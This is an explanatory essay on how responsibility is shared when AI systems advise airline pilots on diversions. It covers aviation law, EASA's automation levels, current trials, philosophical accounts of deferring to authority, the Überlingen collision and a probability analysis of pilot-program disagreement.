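# Pilots' ethical decisions when AI gives recommendations: responsibility and transparency

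## How flight decisions are made and where AI advice enters

Airlines and aircraft manufacturers are developing artificial intelligence (AI) systems that advise pilots during a flight. Such a system might suggest an airport for an unplanned landing, a route round a storm or a way to handle a failed engine, and the pilot can accept or reject the suggestion. Similar systems advise the ground staff who plan and monitor flights. Aviation law that predates these systems makes the pilot in command, normally the captain on an airliner, responsible for the safety of the flight.

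A pilot who follows bad advice from an AI system, or rejects good advice, may harm people, and it is not obvious how the pilot, the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator should share the responsibility. It is also not obvious how far pilots should rely on a suggestion when nobody on the flight deck can inspect its origin, or what pilots, investigators and passengers should know about the system that produced it.

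The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) follows the draft EU AI Act in defining AI as technology that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. A recommendation proposes an option and leaves the choice to the pilot, unlike an instruction, which the pilot must follow, or an automatic action, which the system carries out itself.

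### A diversion and the people who take part

Suppose a passenger collapses with chest pain on a twin-engine airliner during a domestic flight in the United States. A small airport 20 minutes away has a short runway that is wet after a storm, and the local hospital has no cardiac unit. A city airport 40 minutes away has a long, dry runway, and the city has a hospital that treats heart attacks around the clock. A program on the captain's tablet ranks the city airport first.

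A diversion is a landing at an airport other than the planned destination. The captain decides whether to divert, with help from others. The first officer, the second pilot, may fly the aircraft while the captain thinks, or check whether the aircraft can stop on a shorter runway. In a medical emergency, a flight attendant reports on the patient, often with advice from a doctor the airline keeps on call. The air traffic controller clears the aircraft to turn, keeps other traffic out of its way and gives it priority once the crew declares an emergency, but does not choose the airport.

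The dispatcher, who works in the airline's operations centre, planned the flight with the captain and has followed it since departure. The dispatcher has a telephone, more time than the crew and better weather data. Part of the decision was made before the emergency. ICAO's *Annex 2* (2024), the rules of the air published by the United Nations' civil aviation agency, requires pilots to study an alternative course of action before departure in case they cannot complete the flight as planned. The captain and the dispatcher probably looked at both airports that morning.

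The airline has its own interest in the choice of airport. At the city airport it may have mechanics, gates and later flights for the stranded passengers, while an aircraft at the small airport could be stuck overnight. According to *AC 120-101*, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular on operational control, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the FAA instruct airlines to stop suggesting that pilots continue a flight for the sake of the schedule. The board made the recommendation after investigating Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in January 2000 after its pilots had discussed a diversion with company staff by radio. Any such suggestion in 2000 came from a person, but a program that ranks airports could have the same preference built into its scoring, where a pilot would find it harder to recognise.

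### Crew resource management and FOR-DEC

Airlines train crews to handle a decision like this one together. This training, called crew resource management (CRM), grew out of accidents in the 1970s in which someone on the flight deck had information that would have saved the aircraft, but the crew failed to act on it. In December 1978, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, working on a landing-gear fault until the fuel ran out. The other crew members had noticed the fuel level but did not speak up forcefully enough to change the captain's plan. NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and United began teaching CRM in 1981.

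Under CRM, the captain remains in command but asks for the others' views before stating a preference, since a junior pilot who has heard the captain's choice is less likely to object to it. The first officer has a duty to speak up, and to repeat a concern in plainer words if the captain does not respond. Crews also count equipment and ground staff among their resources, and in that sense an AI adviser is one more resource. However, a captain who doubts the first officer's opinion can ask for the reasons and judge the answer, but has only what the designers chose to display when doubting an AI's ranking on a screen.

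FOR-DEC is a method for structuring the discussion. The letters stand for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. Psychologists at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) developed the method with Lufthansa in the 1990s, and many European airlines teach it.

The crew on the imaginary flight begin with the facts: the patient's condition, the fuel, the aircraft's weight, and the weather at both airports. They then list their options, including continuing to the destination, and weigh the risks and benefits of each. Diverting to the small airport gets the patient to a hospital 20 minutes sooner, but it means a harder landing for everyone on board, and the hospital may have to move the patient again. The hyphen in the name marks a pause, in which the crew ask whether they have missed anything. The captain then decides, and the crew divide up the tasks and check as they go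 whether the facts still hold. If the patient's heart stops on the way to the city airport, or a storm closes that airport, they start the process again.

AI advice can enter at any of these steps, and its influence depends on which one. A program that only collects weather reports leaves the options to the crew. A program that draws up the list of airports has more influence, because a crew short of time will rarely add one. A program that ranks the airports has even more, because somebody must already have decided how to weigh 20 minutes of a patient's time against a wet runway. Aviation Week's *Thales Bets On Hybrid AI For Future Automation* describes the resulting position of pilots and controllers as making the final decision without devising the solutions themselves. Under classic FOR-DEC, the people who decide have also done the first three steps, which is how they come to understand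 the situation well enough to notice when it changes.

### What the law says of the pilot in command

ICAO defines the pilot in command as the pilot whom the operator, or the owner in private flying, designates to be in command and charges with the safe conduct of the flight. Under ICAO's Annex 2, this pilot has "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command". The pilot in command is also responsible for operating the aircraft according to the rules of the air, "whether manipulating the controls or not", and may depart from those rules only when safety makes it absolutely necessary. Annex 2 applies without exception over the high seas, and over a country's territory to the extent that it does not conflict with that country's own rules.

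Under the words about manipulating the controls, a captain remains responsible while the first officer or an autopilot flies. Annex 2 also covers one machine that gives advice, the airborne collision avoidance system, which uses radio signals from other aircraft to calculate whether a crew should climb or descend. The system is older, rule-based automation, not AI. ICAO provides that nothing in the rules relieves the pilot in command of the responsibility to take whatever action will best avert a collision, including manoeuvres in response to the system's advisories.

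Under the general American rule, section 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), the pilot in command has direct responsibility for the aircraft's operation and final authority over it. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in part 91 to the extent the emergency requires, and must send a written report if the FAA asks for one.

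In the European Union the equivalent is paragraph CAT.GEN.MPA.105 of *Commission Regulation (EU) No 965/2012* (2012), which calls the pilot in command of an airline flight the commander. The United Kingdom kept the paragraph after leaving the EU, and the UK CAA's *CAT.GEN.MPA.105 Responsibilities of the commander* gives the British version in full. The commander is responsible for the safety of everyone on board from boarding the aircraft until leaving it at the end of the flight. The commander may give all commands and take any appropriate action to keep the aircraft and the people in it safe, and must ensure that the crew follow the airline's procedures and checklists.

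An American pilot *may* deviate from the rules in an emergency. The European wording also imposes a duty to act. When an emergency requires immediate decision and action, the commander *shall* take any action he or she considers necessary, and may deviate from rules, procedures and methods in doing so. This duty also applies to another pilot to whom the commander has delegated the conduct of the flight. A European commander who let a program handle an emergency without forming any view of what was necessary would struggle to show that he or she had fulfilled the duty.

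These provisions make no exception for a pilot who acted on a machine's advice, and they do not require the pilot to follow it. An airline's procedures could require it, however, and the commander must ensure that the crew follow procedures except in an emergency.

The captain has final authority, but rules still limit the choice. On the imaginary flight, the captain needs no emergency power to land somewhere else, but might need it to land above the normal weight limit or in worse weather than the rules allow. Suppose instead that an engine had failed. Under section 121.565, in eCFR's *Subpart T—Flight Operations*, the captain of a twin-engine airliner must then land at the nearest suitable airport, measured by flying time, where a safe landing is possible. If the aircraft has three or more engines and only one has failed, the captain may choose another airport after reasonably judging that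 going there is as safe. On the twin, a program that still ranked the city airport first would be recommending a landing the rule forbids, unless the crew judged the small airport unsuitable. Whether the captain could follow that recommendation would depend on how "suitable" was interpreted, and on whether the captain or the software had interpreted it.

Pilots' organisations regard these texts as the foundation of flight safety. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* (August 2025) calls the pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport and warns of commercial pressure, eroding skills and unjust blame for failures elsewhere in the system. The association represents pilots and has an obvious interest in their authority. Its paper slightly overstates the law by saying Annex 2 gives the pilot final authority over "all flight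 decisions". ICAO's wording covers the disposition of the aircraft while the pilot is in command. Many decisions that shape a flight are made before then, and in the United States the pilot shares them with others.

### The dispatcher's share

Sections 121.533 and 121.535 of the American code, which cover scheduled domestic and international airline flights, make the airline responsible for "operational control". The pilot in command and the dispatcher are jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing the flight. The dispatcher must also monitor the flight, pass on information necessary for its safety, and cancel or re-plan it if either the dispatcher or the pilot thinks it cannot continue safely as planned. According to AirlineGeeks' *Airline Dispatchers* (2025), the two share operational responsibility, while the pilot keeps full control over the aircraft.

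Before departure, the pilot and the dispatcher can each veto the flight. Section 121.663 (eCFR, *Responsibility for dispatch release*) requires both to sign the document that releases the flight, and they may sign only if both believe the flight can be made safely. After take-off, the pilot has more authority. A dispatcher who learns of an emergency that requires immediate action must tell the pilot, find out what the pilot has decided and have the decision recorded. The dispatcher may declare an emergency and act alone only if they cannot reach the pilot. In reply to a question about this limit, the FAA (2010) confirmed that a dispatcher may not unilaterally declare an emergency against the pilot's decision, because the pilot has final authority during flight.

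On charter flights, by contrast, the pilot shares responsibility with the airline's director of operations, for diversions as well as departures. Under section 121.537, the director may delegate the functions of starting, continuing, diverting and ending a flight but "may not delegate the responsibility for those functions". The drafters had human deputies in mind, but the principle readily applies to software. If a charter airline let a program work out where its aircraft should divert, the director would still be responsible for the result.

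These rules matter for AI because much of its advice reaches the pilot through the dispatcher. In 2021, Alaska Airlines adopted a program called Flyways that suggests more efficient routes to its dispatchers, who accept or reject them. The captain then receives an ordinary flight plan with the dispatcher's name on it and may not know that a program proposed the route. Both signatures carry the same responsibility as before, even if the dispatcher accepted the suggestion without checking it and the captain had less chance to question it. The EU has no comparable rule of joint responsibility, so a European captain who receives such a route shares legal responsibility with the airline as a company, not with a named person in the operations centre.

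### Five meanings that "responsible" can have

Calling the captain responsible can mean one or more of several things, and arguments about AI often shift from one meaning to another. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a sea captain who was responsible for his passengers' safety, got drunk, and was responsible for the loss of the ship. "Responsible" means something different each time. Five meanings need separating here, and the diversion example can illustrate all of them if we extend it.

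The captain follows the program's advice and heads for the city airport. The patient dies ten minutes before landing. Investigators later find that the program had excluded the small airport because its data showed the runway as closed for repairs. The runway had reopened a week earlier, but the airline had not loaded the update.

*Authority* is the power, in law and in practice, to make a decision and have it carried out. The captain clearly had full legal authority but had less in practice than it seemed, because the program had removed one of the two real options before the captain saw the list. A captain with time to radio the small airport could have recovered that option.

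*Role responsibility* means the duties that come with a post. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone on board, the dispatcher for monitoring the flight and passing on what the crew needed to know, and the airline for operational control, which plausibly includes keeping its software's data up to date. The manufacturer also had duties, such as making the program show the date of its runway data. People hold role responsibilities before anything goes wrong, and several people can each hold them in full at the same time.

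*Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision and answer for it to someone entitled to ask. If the captain had used emergency powers on this flight, he or she would have to submit a written report of any deviation from the rules within ten days of returning to base. The airline would want an explanation in any case. A captain who could say only that the program ranked the city airport first would be giving a poor explanation. The rest would have to come from the airline and then the manufacturer, who know why the program ranked it first.

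*Liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm. It often falls on whoever can pay or whoever ran the operation, whether or not they behaved badly. The patient's family would most likely sue the airline, and the airline might try to recover money from the software's supplier.

*Blameworthiness* means morally deserving criticism for what one did. It depends on what the person knew or should have known and on how much control they had. The captain had good reason to trust a program that the airline supplied and no sign that its data were old, so blame seems misplaced. But if the captain had read that morning that the runway was open again, and had forgotten it once the ranking appeared, some blame would be fair.

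A pilot can therefore have some of the five without the others. The captain in this story had authority, role responsibility and accountability, but probably little liability and perhaps no blame. The law of command firmly settles authority and role responsibility, and much of accountability. Having final authority is not enough to make a pilot blameworthy, because blame depends on what the pilot knew and could control, and AI advice affects both.

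### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI systems on a four-level scale by how much they take over from the pilot. EASA (2026) presented a version of the scale in a paper submitted in September to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. It runs from Level 0, which has no link to decisions, to Level 3, where people intervene little or not at all. EASA's guidance divides Levels 1 and 2 further. The last column of the table applies the scale to the diversion.

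| Level | What the AI system does | In the diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0, information automation | Gathers and analyses information without direct contact with the user and without a link to any decision | Sorts data from past flights for the airline |
| 1A, augmentation | Helps the pilot to obtain or interpret information | Shows weather, runway length and flying time for each airport |
| 1B, assistance | Helps the pilot to decide and to select an action | Ranks the city airport first and leaves the choice and the flying to the crew |
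| 2A, cooperation | Carries out tasks along lines the pilot has set, and reports back | Plans the route and steers the aircraft along it after the captain picks the airport |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts jointly with the pilot, who supervises, with a division of work that can change during the task | Picks the airport and starts the turn, while the captain can overrule it |
| 3, advanced automation | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | Diverts and lands with no pilot supervising |

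A diversion adviser belongs at Level 1B in EASA's scheme. It goes beyond providing information by comparing airports and recommending one, but nothing happens until a pilot acts. The user keeps full authority at Levels 1A to 2A. At Level 2B that authority becomes partial, because the system makes some decisions that take effect unless the pilot intervenes.

The classification applies to each function separately. One tablet could show weather at 1A and rank airports at 1B, and a software update that let it send the chosen route straight to the aircraft's flight computer could move it to 2A. A higher level does not mean greater danger. A 2A system that tuned the radios would rank above the diversion adviser, though a wrong frequency seldom kills anyone. EASA therefore scales its requirements to the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system, as well as to the level.

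At Level 1B, the crew has "full authority" in the allocation of tasks on paper, but a tired crew with a dying passenger may not use it. EASA's 2026 paper acknowledges that people may trust a system's outputs too much or too little, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The agency suggests several questions for authorities to ask applicants, including who remains responsible for a decision "in the case of advanced automation". Limiting this question to advanced automation suggests that EASA thinks the existing law of command already answers it for Level 1 systems that give advice.

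### What exists in late 2026

AI advice is most advanced on the ground, in planning tools like the one at Alaska Airlines. These tools don't have to be part of the aircraft's certified equipment, and dispatchers have minutes or hours to check their proposals. EASA would base the regulatory requirements on how thoroughly people check a tool's outputs. In its view, a tool may need no qualification if someone verifies its outputs fully and independently. Otherwise, an organisation that relies on those outputs should have the tool qualified to a level that fits the risk. This approach is sensible, but it gives suppliers and airlines a reason to overstate how thoroughly people check the outputs.

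AI on the flight deck is still mostly in trials. Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said in October 2024 that the agency's framework would allow it to certify a first Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Almost two years later, EASA still listed assistance to aircrew among the uses that industry was exploring. The agency can approve systems before its rules are finished, and according to its AI roadmap, it has applied its guidance to individual certification projects through special conditions. The examples in its 2024 concept paper include a program that suggests radio frequencies, a Boeing automatic taxiing system and a virtual co-pilot called Proxima.

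DLR has taken part in several of the trials. In the European project DARWIN, partners tested a digital co-pilot on real aircraft with crews aboard and simulated emergencies, according to DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted*. They want it to reduce pilots' workload, particularly on future flights with smaller crews. A second assistant, AIR-DA, is closer to the diversion case because it supports the pilot's decisions during cruise. DLR (2025) put pilots through three flight situations, once with the assistant and once without, and recorded where their attention went. The study is part of the EU-funded project JARVIS and examines the assistant's effect on situational awareness, workload and decision-making, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*. *Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit* (Djartov and Würfel, 2025) describes another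 DLR research project, the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System, on AI decision support for crews.

Avionics companies are working towards the same goal. Thales is developing AI for air traffic management and large drones first, as a step towards commercial cockpits. NBAA (2025), the American business aviation association, reports that Honeywell's Anthem flight deck could today offer automated engine-start checklists or route optimisation, and could later manage whole phases of flight if regulators allow it.

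FOR-DEC AI, from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, is the product that most resembles the adviser on the imaginary flight. It takes crews through the FOR-DEC steps, organises operational information, compares options and points out uncertainty. EASA showed it at its AI Days in Cologne in September 2026 as one of ten finalists in the AI Olympics contest. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the ten came from 50 submissions and that conference attendees voted on the medals. EASA had admitted only the first 50 entries to arrive, so a place in the final is publicity and not any kind of approval.

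Kairós Aeroespacial's brochure, *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, is marketing and should be read as such. It states that Kairós validated the system in its Airbus A350 simulator, but gives no results. It also invites airlines to become early adopters and investors to fund certification, so Kairós had neither when the brochure was written. The brochure's third step is "Risks", without the benefits that the original method sets beside them. The fourth, "Decision", is described as "Select optimal response strategy", as though there were one best answer for the crew to find. On the imaginary flight, there is no best answer until somebody has weighed one passenger's chances against a harder landing for all the others. Kairós insists that the pilot remains the decision-maker and that the crew can trace the software's reasoning.

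The rules are at a similar stage. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025, with general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. Comments closed in March 2026, and according to Ryan, the agency had still not published its responses in September. A second proposal is meant to apply the standards to particular fields of aviation. In June, EASA also released for comment a new issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3.

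Pilots' unions and manufacturers describe AI's role in similar terms. In *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), the European and international pilots' associations jointly state that AI must support pilots and that humans must keep full control and accountability. A Honeywell representative told NBAA that "the human is always the captain". The unions are defending their members' authority. Manufacturers also benefit from this position, because a product that only advises leaves the decision, and much of the responsibility for it, with the customer's pilot.

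## When a pilot should follow a machine's advice

The law lets a captain accept or reject a recommendation but gives little guidance on which to do. A captain who accepted every recommendation would catch none of the program's mistakes, and one who ignored them all would make mistakes the program could have prevented. Philosophers have asked when people should follow the advice of human experts, and aviation already has an answer for one older machine, the collision-avoidance system on airliners.

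### Weighing advice or deferring to it

Suppose the captain of the medical flight leans towards the small airport and then sees that the program ranks the city airport first. The captain can weigh the ranking as evidence, alongside the wet runway, the doctor's opinion and the first officer's view, and may or may not change course as a result. Or the captain can drop the earlier view and adopt the program's, because the program is right more often. Philosophers call this second approach pre-emption, meaning that the advice replaces the person's own reasons rather than adding to them.

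A serious argument for pre-emption is that if an adviser is more reliable than you are, mixing your own opinion into its answers will tend to make them worse. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this the track-record argument and traces it to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. Raz wrote mainly about laws and orders, which concern what people do, and Zagzebski extended his reasoning to what people believe.

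The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authorities, such as a doctor whose diagnosis is a reason to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act. A machine's ranking of airports resembles the diagnosis, while an air traffic controller's instruction to descend is a directive, which a pilot has reason to follow without first working out whether descending is the best plan.

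### Raz's account of authority

Raz asks in *The Problem of Authority* (2006) how anyone can be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority must serve the people who obey it. Placani (2021) sets out the parts of the theory in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Air traffic control illustrates these parts well.

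Under the normal justification thesis, an authority is legitimate only if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. For example, a pilot flying in cloud has a strong reason to avoid other aircraft. The controller has radar, so the pilot can avoid them better by following the controller's instructions than by looking out of the window.

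Raz adds an independence condition, which requires that acting well in the matter be more important than deciding for oneself. Most people, for example, would not let an expert choose their spouse, however good the expert's record. Flying rarely raises this difficulty, since passengers gain nothing from a captain's self-expression. It may arise when a captain must weigh one passenger's chances against a risk to everyone else, if we think a person should make that choice.

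Under the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. A diversion program that gave heavy weight to the airline's spare gates would fit this thesis poorly, because the captain's first concern is the safety of those on board.

The pre-emption thesis follows from the others. Placani compares it to a court ruling. Once a judge has heard both sides and ruled, the parties can no longer act on the arguments they lost, because the ruling already takes account of those arguments and acting on them would count them twice. Raz calls a reason not to act on certain other reasons an "exclusionary" reason, and its scope is limited. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manager's order may exclude an employee's belief that another method is more efficient, but not the fact that the task is dangerous or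 immoral.

Placani mainly objects that people often cannot know whether an authority passes Raz's tests, because the values at stake may not be comparable or the best course of action may be unclear even afterwards. Passing the tests may also justify only acting *as if* the authority were legitimate, not believing that it is. The main objection has more force for diversions than for collisions. Everyone can see whether two aircraft missed each other, but a crew that lands safely at the city airport never finds out how the landing at the small one would have gone, so nobody can easily establish how often a diversion program is right.

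### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Lange argues that some AI systems could qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities", meaning systems much better placed than their users to reach the truth in some field. The underlying definition, from the philosopher Christoph Jäger, also requires that the user recognise this advantage and that the authority be able and prepared to help the user reach the truth. Some philosophers think an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons. Lange considers the requirement of beliefs a mistake, because AI systems already seem to fill the role.

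Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, disagree. They hold that an AI system cannot have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions, and that accuracy alone does not oblige people to rely on it. They allow AI only a weak form of authority in certain contexts, according to IBME's *New Publication*, a notice from their colleagues in biomedical ethics at the University of Zurich. For a captain, a reliable ranking is evidence whether or not the program counts as an expert. The more important question is whether the captain should let the ranking replace other evidence, and Lange also rejects full pre-emption.

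He gives three reasons. First, an authority can overlook something its user knows, and a program with a strong record encourages users to assume that it has considered everything. Second, users have trouble noticing when they should stop trusting an AI system, because it shows none of the hesitation or muddled reasoning that reveals when a human expert is failing. Finally, users who discard their own reasoning for an unexplained output are left with no reasoning to use. A captain in that position would know which airport to fly to but could not tell whether a change in the wind mattered.

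Lange proposes that users treat the output as a contribution to their own reasoning. They should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has independent information that the system plausibly did not consider.

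Otherwise, Lange writes, the user defers. This makes his position closer to pre-emption than its name, the "total evidence" view, suggests, because someone who weighed all the evidence would let a strong opinion count even when none of the four exceptions applied. The list is still useful because a crew can run through it in a minute. Lange accepts that few current AI systems would easily meet the standard for authority, which includes sustained accuracy and a way for users to detect failures. He names aerospace among the fields where the effort to meet it is worthwhile.

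### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 freighter carrying two pilots approached each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. They collided near Überlingen, on Lake Constance, and everyone died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, reconstructs the last minutes in both cockpits.

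Both aircraft had TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, which is not AI. It first issues a traffic advisory to alert the crew. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed command to climb or descend. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend".

One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. A colleague had gone to rest, and the controller was also handling a late Airbus from a second workstation, on another frequency. He noticed the conflict too late to keep the required separation. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he began telling the Tupolev to descend quickly. Its commander, an instructor supervising the pilot at the controls, ordered the descent before the controller had finished speaking. Just as the message ended, TCAS issued a command for the Tupolev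 to climb.

A copilot who had no duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. "Descend?" the copilot asked. The controller then repeated his instruction and said the other aircraft was to the right, when it was on the left. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS called for a steeper climb, and the copilot spoke up again, without effect.

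TCAS had commanded the Boeing to descend. The captain was alone at the controls because the first officer had gone to the lavatory. He switched off the autopilot within about two seconds and reached the required rate of descent in twelve. The crew reported their descent to Zurich as soon as the frequency was free, but the controller was busy with the Airbus and did not hear them. Both aircraft were now descending at almost the same rate.

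The Tupolev commander had two conflicting orders and seconds to choose between them. The BFU finds it understandable that he thought his choice was correct. It suggests he may have trusted controllers highly, doubted that TCAS entitled him to deviate from their instructions, or not known that the other crew would normally receive the opposite command. His training had included no simulator practice with TCAS, and the rules were little help. ICAO's procedures left pilots their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. The Tupolev's flight manual called obeying controllers one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, but elsewhere prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS command. The BFU listed these contradictions among the causes of the accident, along with the controller's late instruction, the crew's descent against the TCAS command and the staffing in Zurich.

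Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey resolution advisories regardless of what a controller told them before, during or after the advisory. In May 2004 it asked for uniform rules requiring pilots to respond immediately, unless this would endanger the aircraft, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. ICAO's operating procedures now give the advisory priority over a controller's conflicting instruction, unless following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. A resolution advisory is therefore an instruction in practice, although the pilot in command keeps final authority.

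### Why the TCAS rule does not carry over to diversions

The commander gave more weight to the source that seemed better informed, as a careful person normally does with conflicting advice. But neither he nor the controller knew that the Boeing's crew had received a TCAS advisory to descend. TCAS did not yet send its advisories to controllers automatically, and nobody on the Tupolev reacted to the Boeing crew's radio report.

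Obeying TCAS is valuable because it coordinates both aircraft. It hardly matters which side of the road a country drives on, as long as everyone uses the same one, and a driver who chooses the other side is dangerous even if he or she has good reasons. Similarly, either aircraft could have climbed, provided the other descended. A pilot who manoeuvres against TCAS takes a risk on his or her own judgement and also makes it dangerous for the other crew to obey. When the Boeing crew correctly followed a second command to descend faster, the vertical gap between the aircraft shrank. TCAS could reverse its commands in some circumstances, but only if the aircraft had moved more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and they never did. The BFU concluded that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere comply with it.

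The other reason to follow the advice is that the pilot has little time to check it. At high altitude, TCAS issues a resolution advisory about 35 seconds before the closest approach and is designed for the pilot to start responding within five. Checking with the controller could use up the time needed to escape. Looking outside would not have helped much either. The Tupolev crew had seen the Boeing, but the aircraft were closing at about 710 knots in the dark, and neither crew could have judged the other aircraft's height or distance until the last few seconds. The BFU accepts that the pilot should have the final decision in principle, but adds that the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

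A TCAS command fits Raz's account of authority almost perfectly. Pilots have reason to avoid a collision, and they do so best by letting the command replace their own judgement. It gives them reason to disregard only certain things, such as the controller's instruction and their own estimate of the other aircraft's height, but not a mountain below. The Tupolev's manual gave terrain warnings priority over TCAS.

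Lange's exceptions, however, would have wrongly given the commander grounds not to defer to the machine, because the controller, a comparably reliable authority, disagreed with it. Lange's account concerns what to believe when there is time to think, and it suits a decision to divert much better.

On the medical flight, no other crew is relying on the captain to follow the program. The captain has several minutes to decide and can change course again if a choice turns out badly. The people on board also know things that may not be in the program's data, such as how the patient looks or how confident the first officer is about landing on a short, wet runway. TCAS is designed only to prevent collisions, whereas choosing an airport involves medicine, weather, aircraft performance and a judgement about whose risk matters most.

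A crew with an uncontrolled fire may have so little time that following the first reasonable suggestion is better than comparing three. Coordination can also be a reason to follow a machine's advice. If snow closes a large airport and 40 aircraft need somewhere else to land, a captain who ignores the plan for distributing them may take a space that another aircraft needs more urgently. But controllers can issue instructions in that situation, and a ranking on the captain's tablet is still only advice, even when other aircraft are also diverting.

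### When the pilot and the program disagree

A calculation shows how much a disagreement with the program should worry a captain. Suppose that exactly one of two airports is the right choice, and that pilots deciding alone pick it 80% of the time and the program 90%. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

The program is right and the pilot wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of all cases. The pilot is right and the program wrong in 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. They therefore disagree in 0.26 of cases, and in those the program is right with probability 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. In general, if *a* is the program's accuracy and *p* the pilot's, the probability that the program is right when they disagree is

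*a*(1 − *p*) / [*a*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *a*)].

With no other information, the captain should follow the program. This supports the track-record argument, since a captain who always follows the program is right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for one who never does. Weighing the evidence leads to the same airport as pre-emption, but with less confidence. A captain who simply deferred would still think the program 90% likely to be right, while one who counted the disagreement as evidence would put the figure at 69%. The disagreement therefore roughly triples the chance that the program is wrong, from 10% to 31%, which is a good reason to spend two minutes checking.

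How bad each possible mistake would be also matters. At these accuracies, the odds that the program is right are 2.25 to 1. If wrongly following it would be more than 2.25 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the captain should reject it despite thinking it is probably right. This could apply if the program recommended a short runway where an error could injure everyone on board, while the alternative risked only a long delay.

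Suppose the pilot knows something the program does not use, for example that the city hospital has just stopped accepting heart patients, and that in cases like this the program's accuracy falls to 50% while the pilot's stays at 80%. The program is right and the pilot wrong in 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 of cases, and the pilot is right and the program wrong in 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. When they disagree, the program is therefore right only 20% of the time. The pilot is more likely to be right in a disagreement whenever the program's accuracy is below the pilot's, which here means below 80%.

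A captain has reason to adjust the program's ranking for a factor only if the program left that factor out. If the program had already allowed for the hospital's closure and still ranked the city airport first, a captain who marked the airport down for the closure would be counting the same fact twice, which Raz's pre-emption thesis warns against. A captain can avoid this mistake only if the display shows which facts the program used.

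The pilot's 80% accuracy is also an average over easy and hard cases. If a captain who feels certain is right 95% of the time, the program is right in only about 32% of their disagreements in those cases. But this applies only to pilots who are more accurate when they feel more certain, and pilots get little feedback on diversions to help them learn whether they are.

In practice, the captain's and the program's errors are rarely independent. Both may rely on the same weather forecast or the same outdated runway notice. A captain who sees the program's ranking first may also be swayed by it, as simulator experiments have found. The table keeps the accuracies at 80% and 90% and varies how often both are wrong at the same time.

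| Both wrong | They disagree | Program right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of cases | 30% | 67% | 100% |
| 2% (independent errors) | 26% | 69% | 97% |
| 6% | 18% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% (as often as possible) | 10% | 100% | 89% |

As the pilot's and the program's errors overlap more, disagreements become rarer and the program is right in a larger share of them. Agreement also becomes less reassuring. In the bottom row, the pilot makes every mistake the program makes and some others, so the pilot's agreement is no evidence that the program is right. A captain who wants an independent check should therefore form a view before looking at the ranking, or consult a source that the program does not use.

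Constant deference could also make pilots less accurate. Lange warns that experts who always follow AI may lose the skill to challenge it. If the pilot's accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, the program would be right in 86% of ordinary disagreements, and deferring would look even wiser. But pilots are still needed for cases where the program misses something important and its accuracy falls to 50%. In those cases, the pilot would be right in only 60% of disagreements instead of 80%.

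### Following, checking and rejecting

A pilot can defensibly follow a diversion program's advice without further checks if tests on similar flights have shown the program to be more accurate than crews, its data are current, and nobody on board knows of anything important that it left out. A shortage of time strengthens the case for following the advice, but only if the program has passed such tests.

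A pilot who disagrees with the program should usually check its advice, and should also check if any of Lange's four warning signs appears and there is time. A check is worth making if it could change the decision and the pilot can finish it before the delay does harm. If the program uses an outdated runway notice, a radio call to the airport will expose the mistake, but asking the dispatcher may not, because the dispatcher may have the same notice.

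Rejecting the advice is defensible when the captain can point to a fact the program missed, a sign that it is malfunctioning or a danger it underrates. It is also defensible when following the advice would break a rule and no emergency justifies breaking it. Experienced pilots sometimes notice trouble before they can say what it is, so a strong feeling that the program is wrong is a good reason to check. If checking is impossible and following the advice could be disastrous, the feeling is also a good reason to reject it. If a check finds nothing, the feeling alone is a weak reason to overrule a program with a better record.

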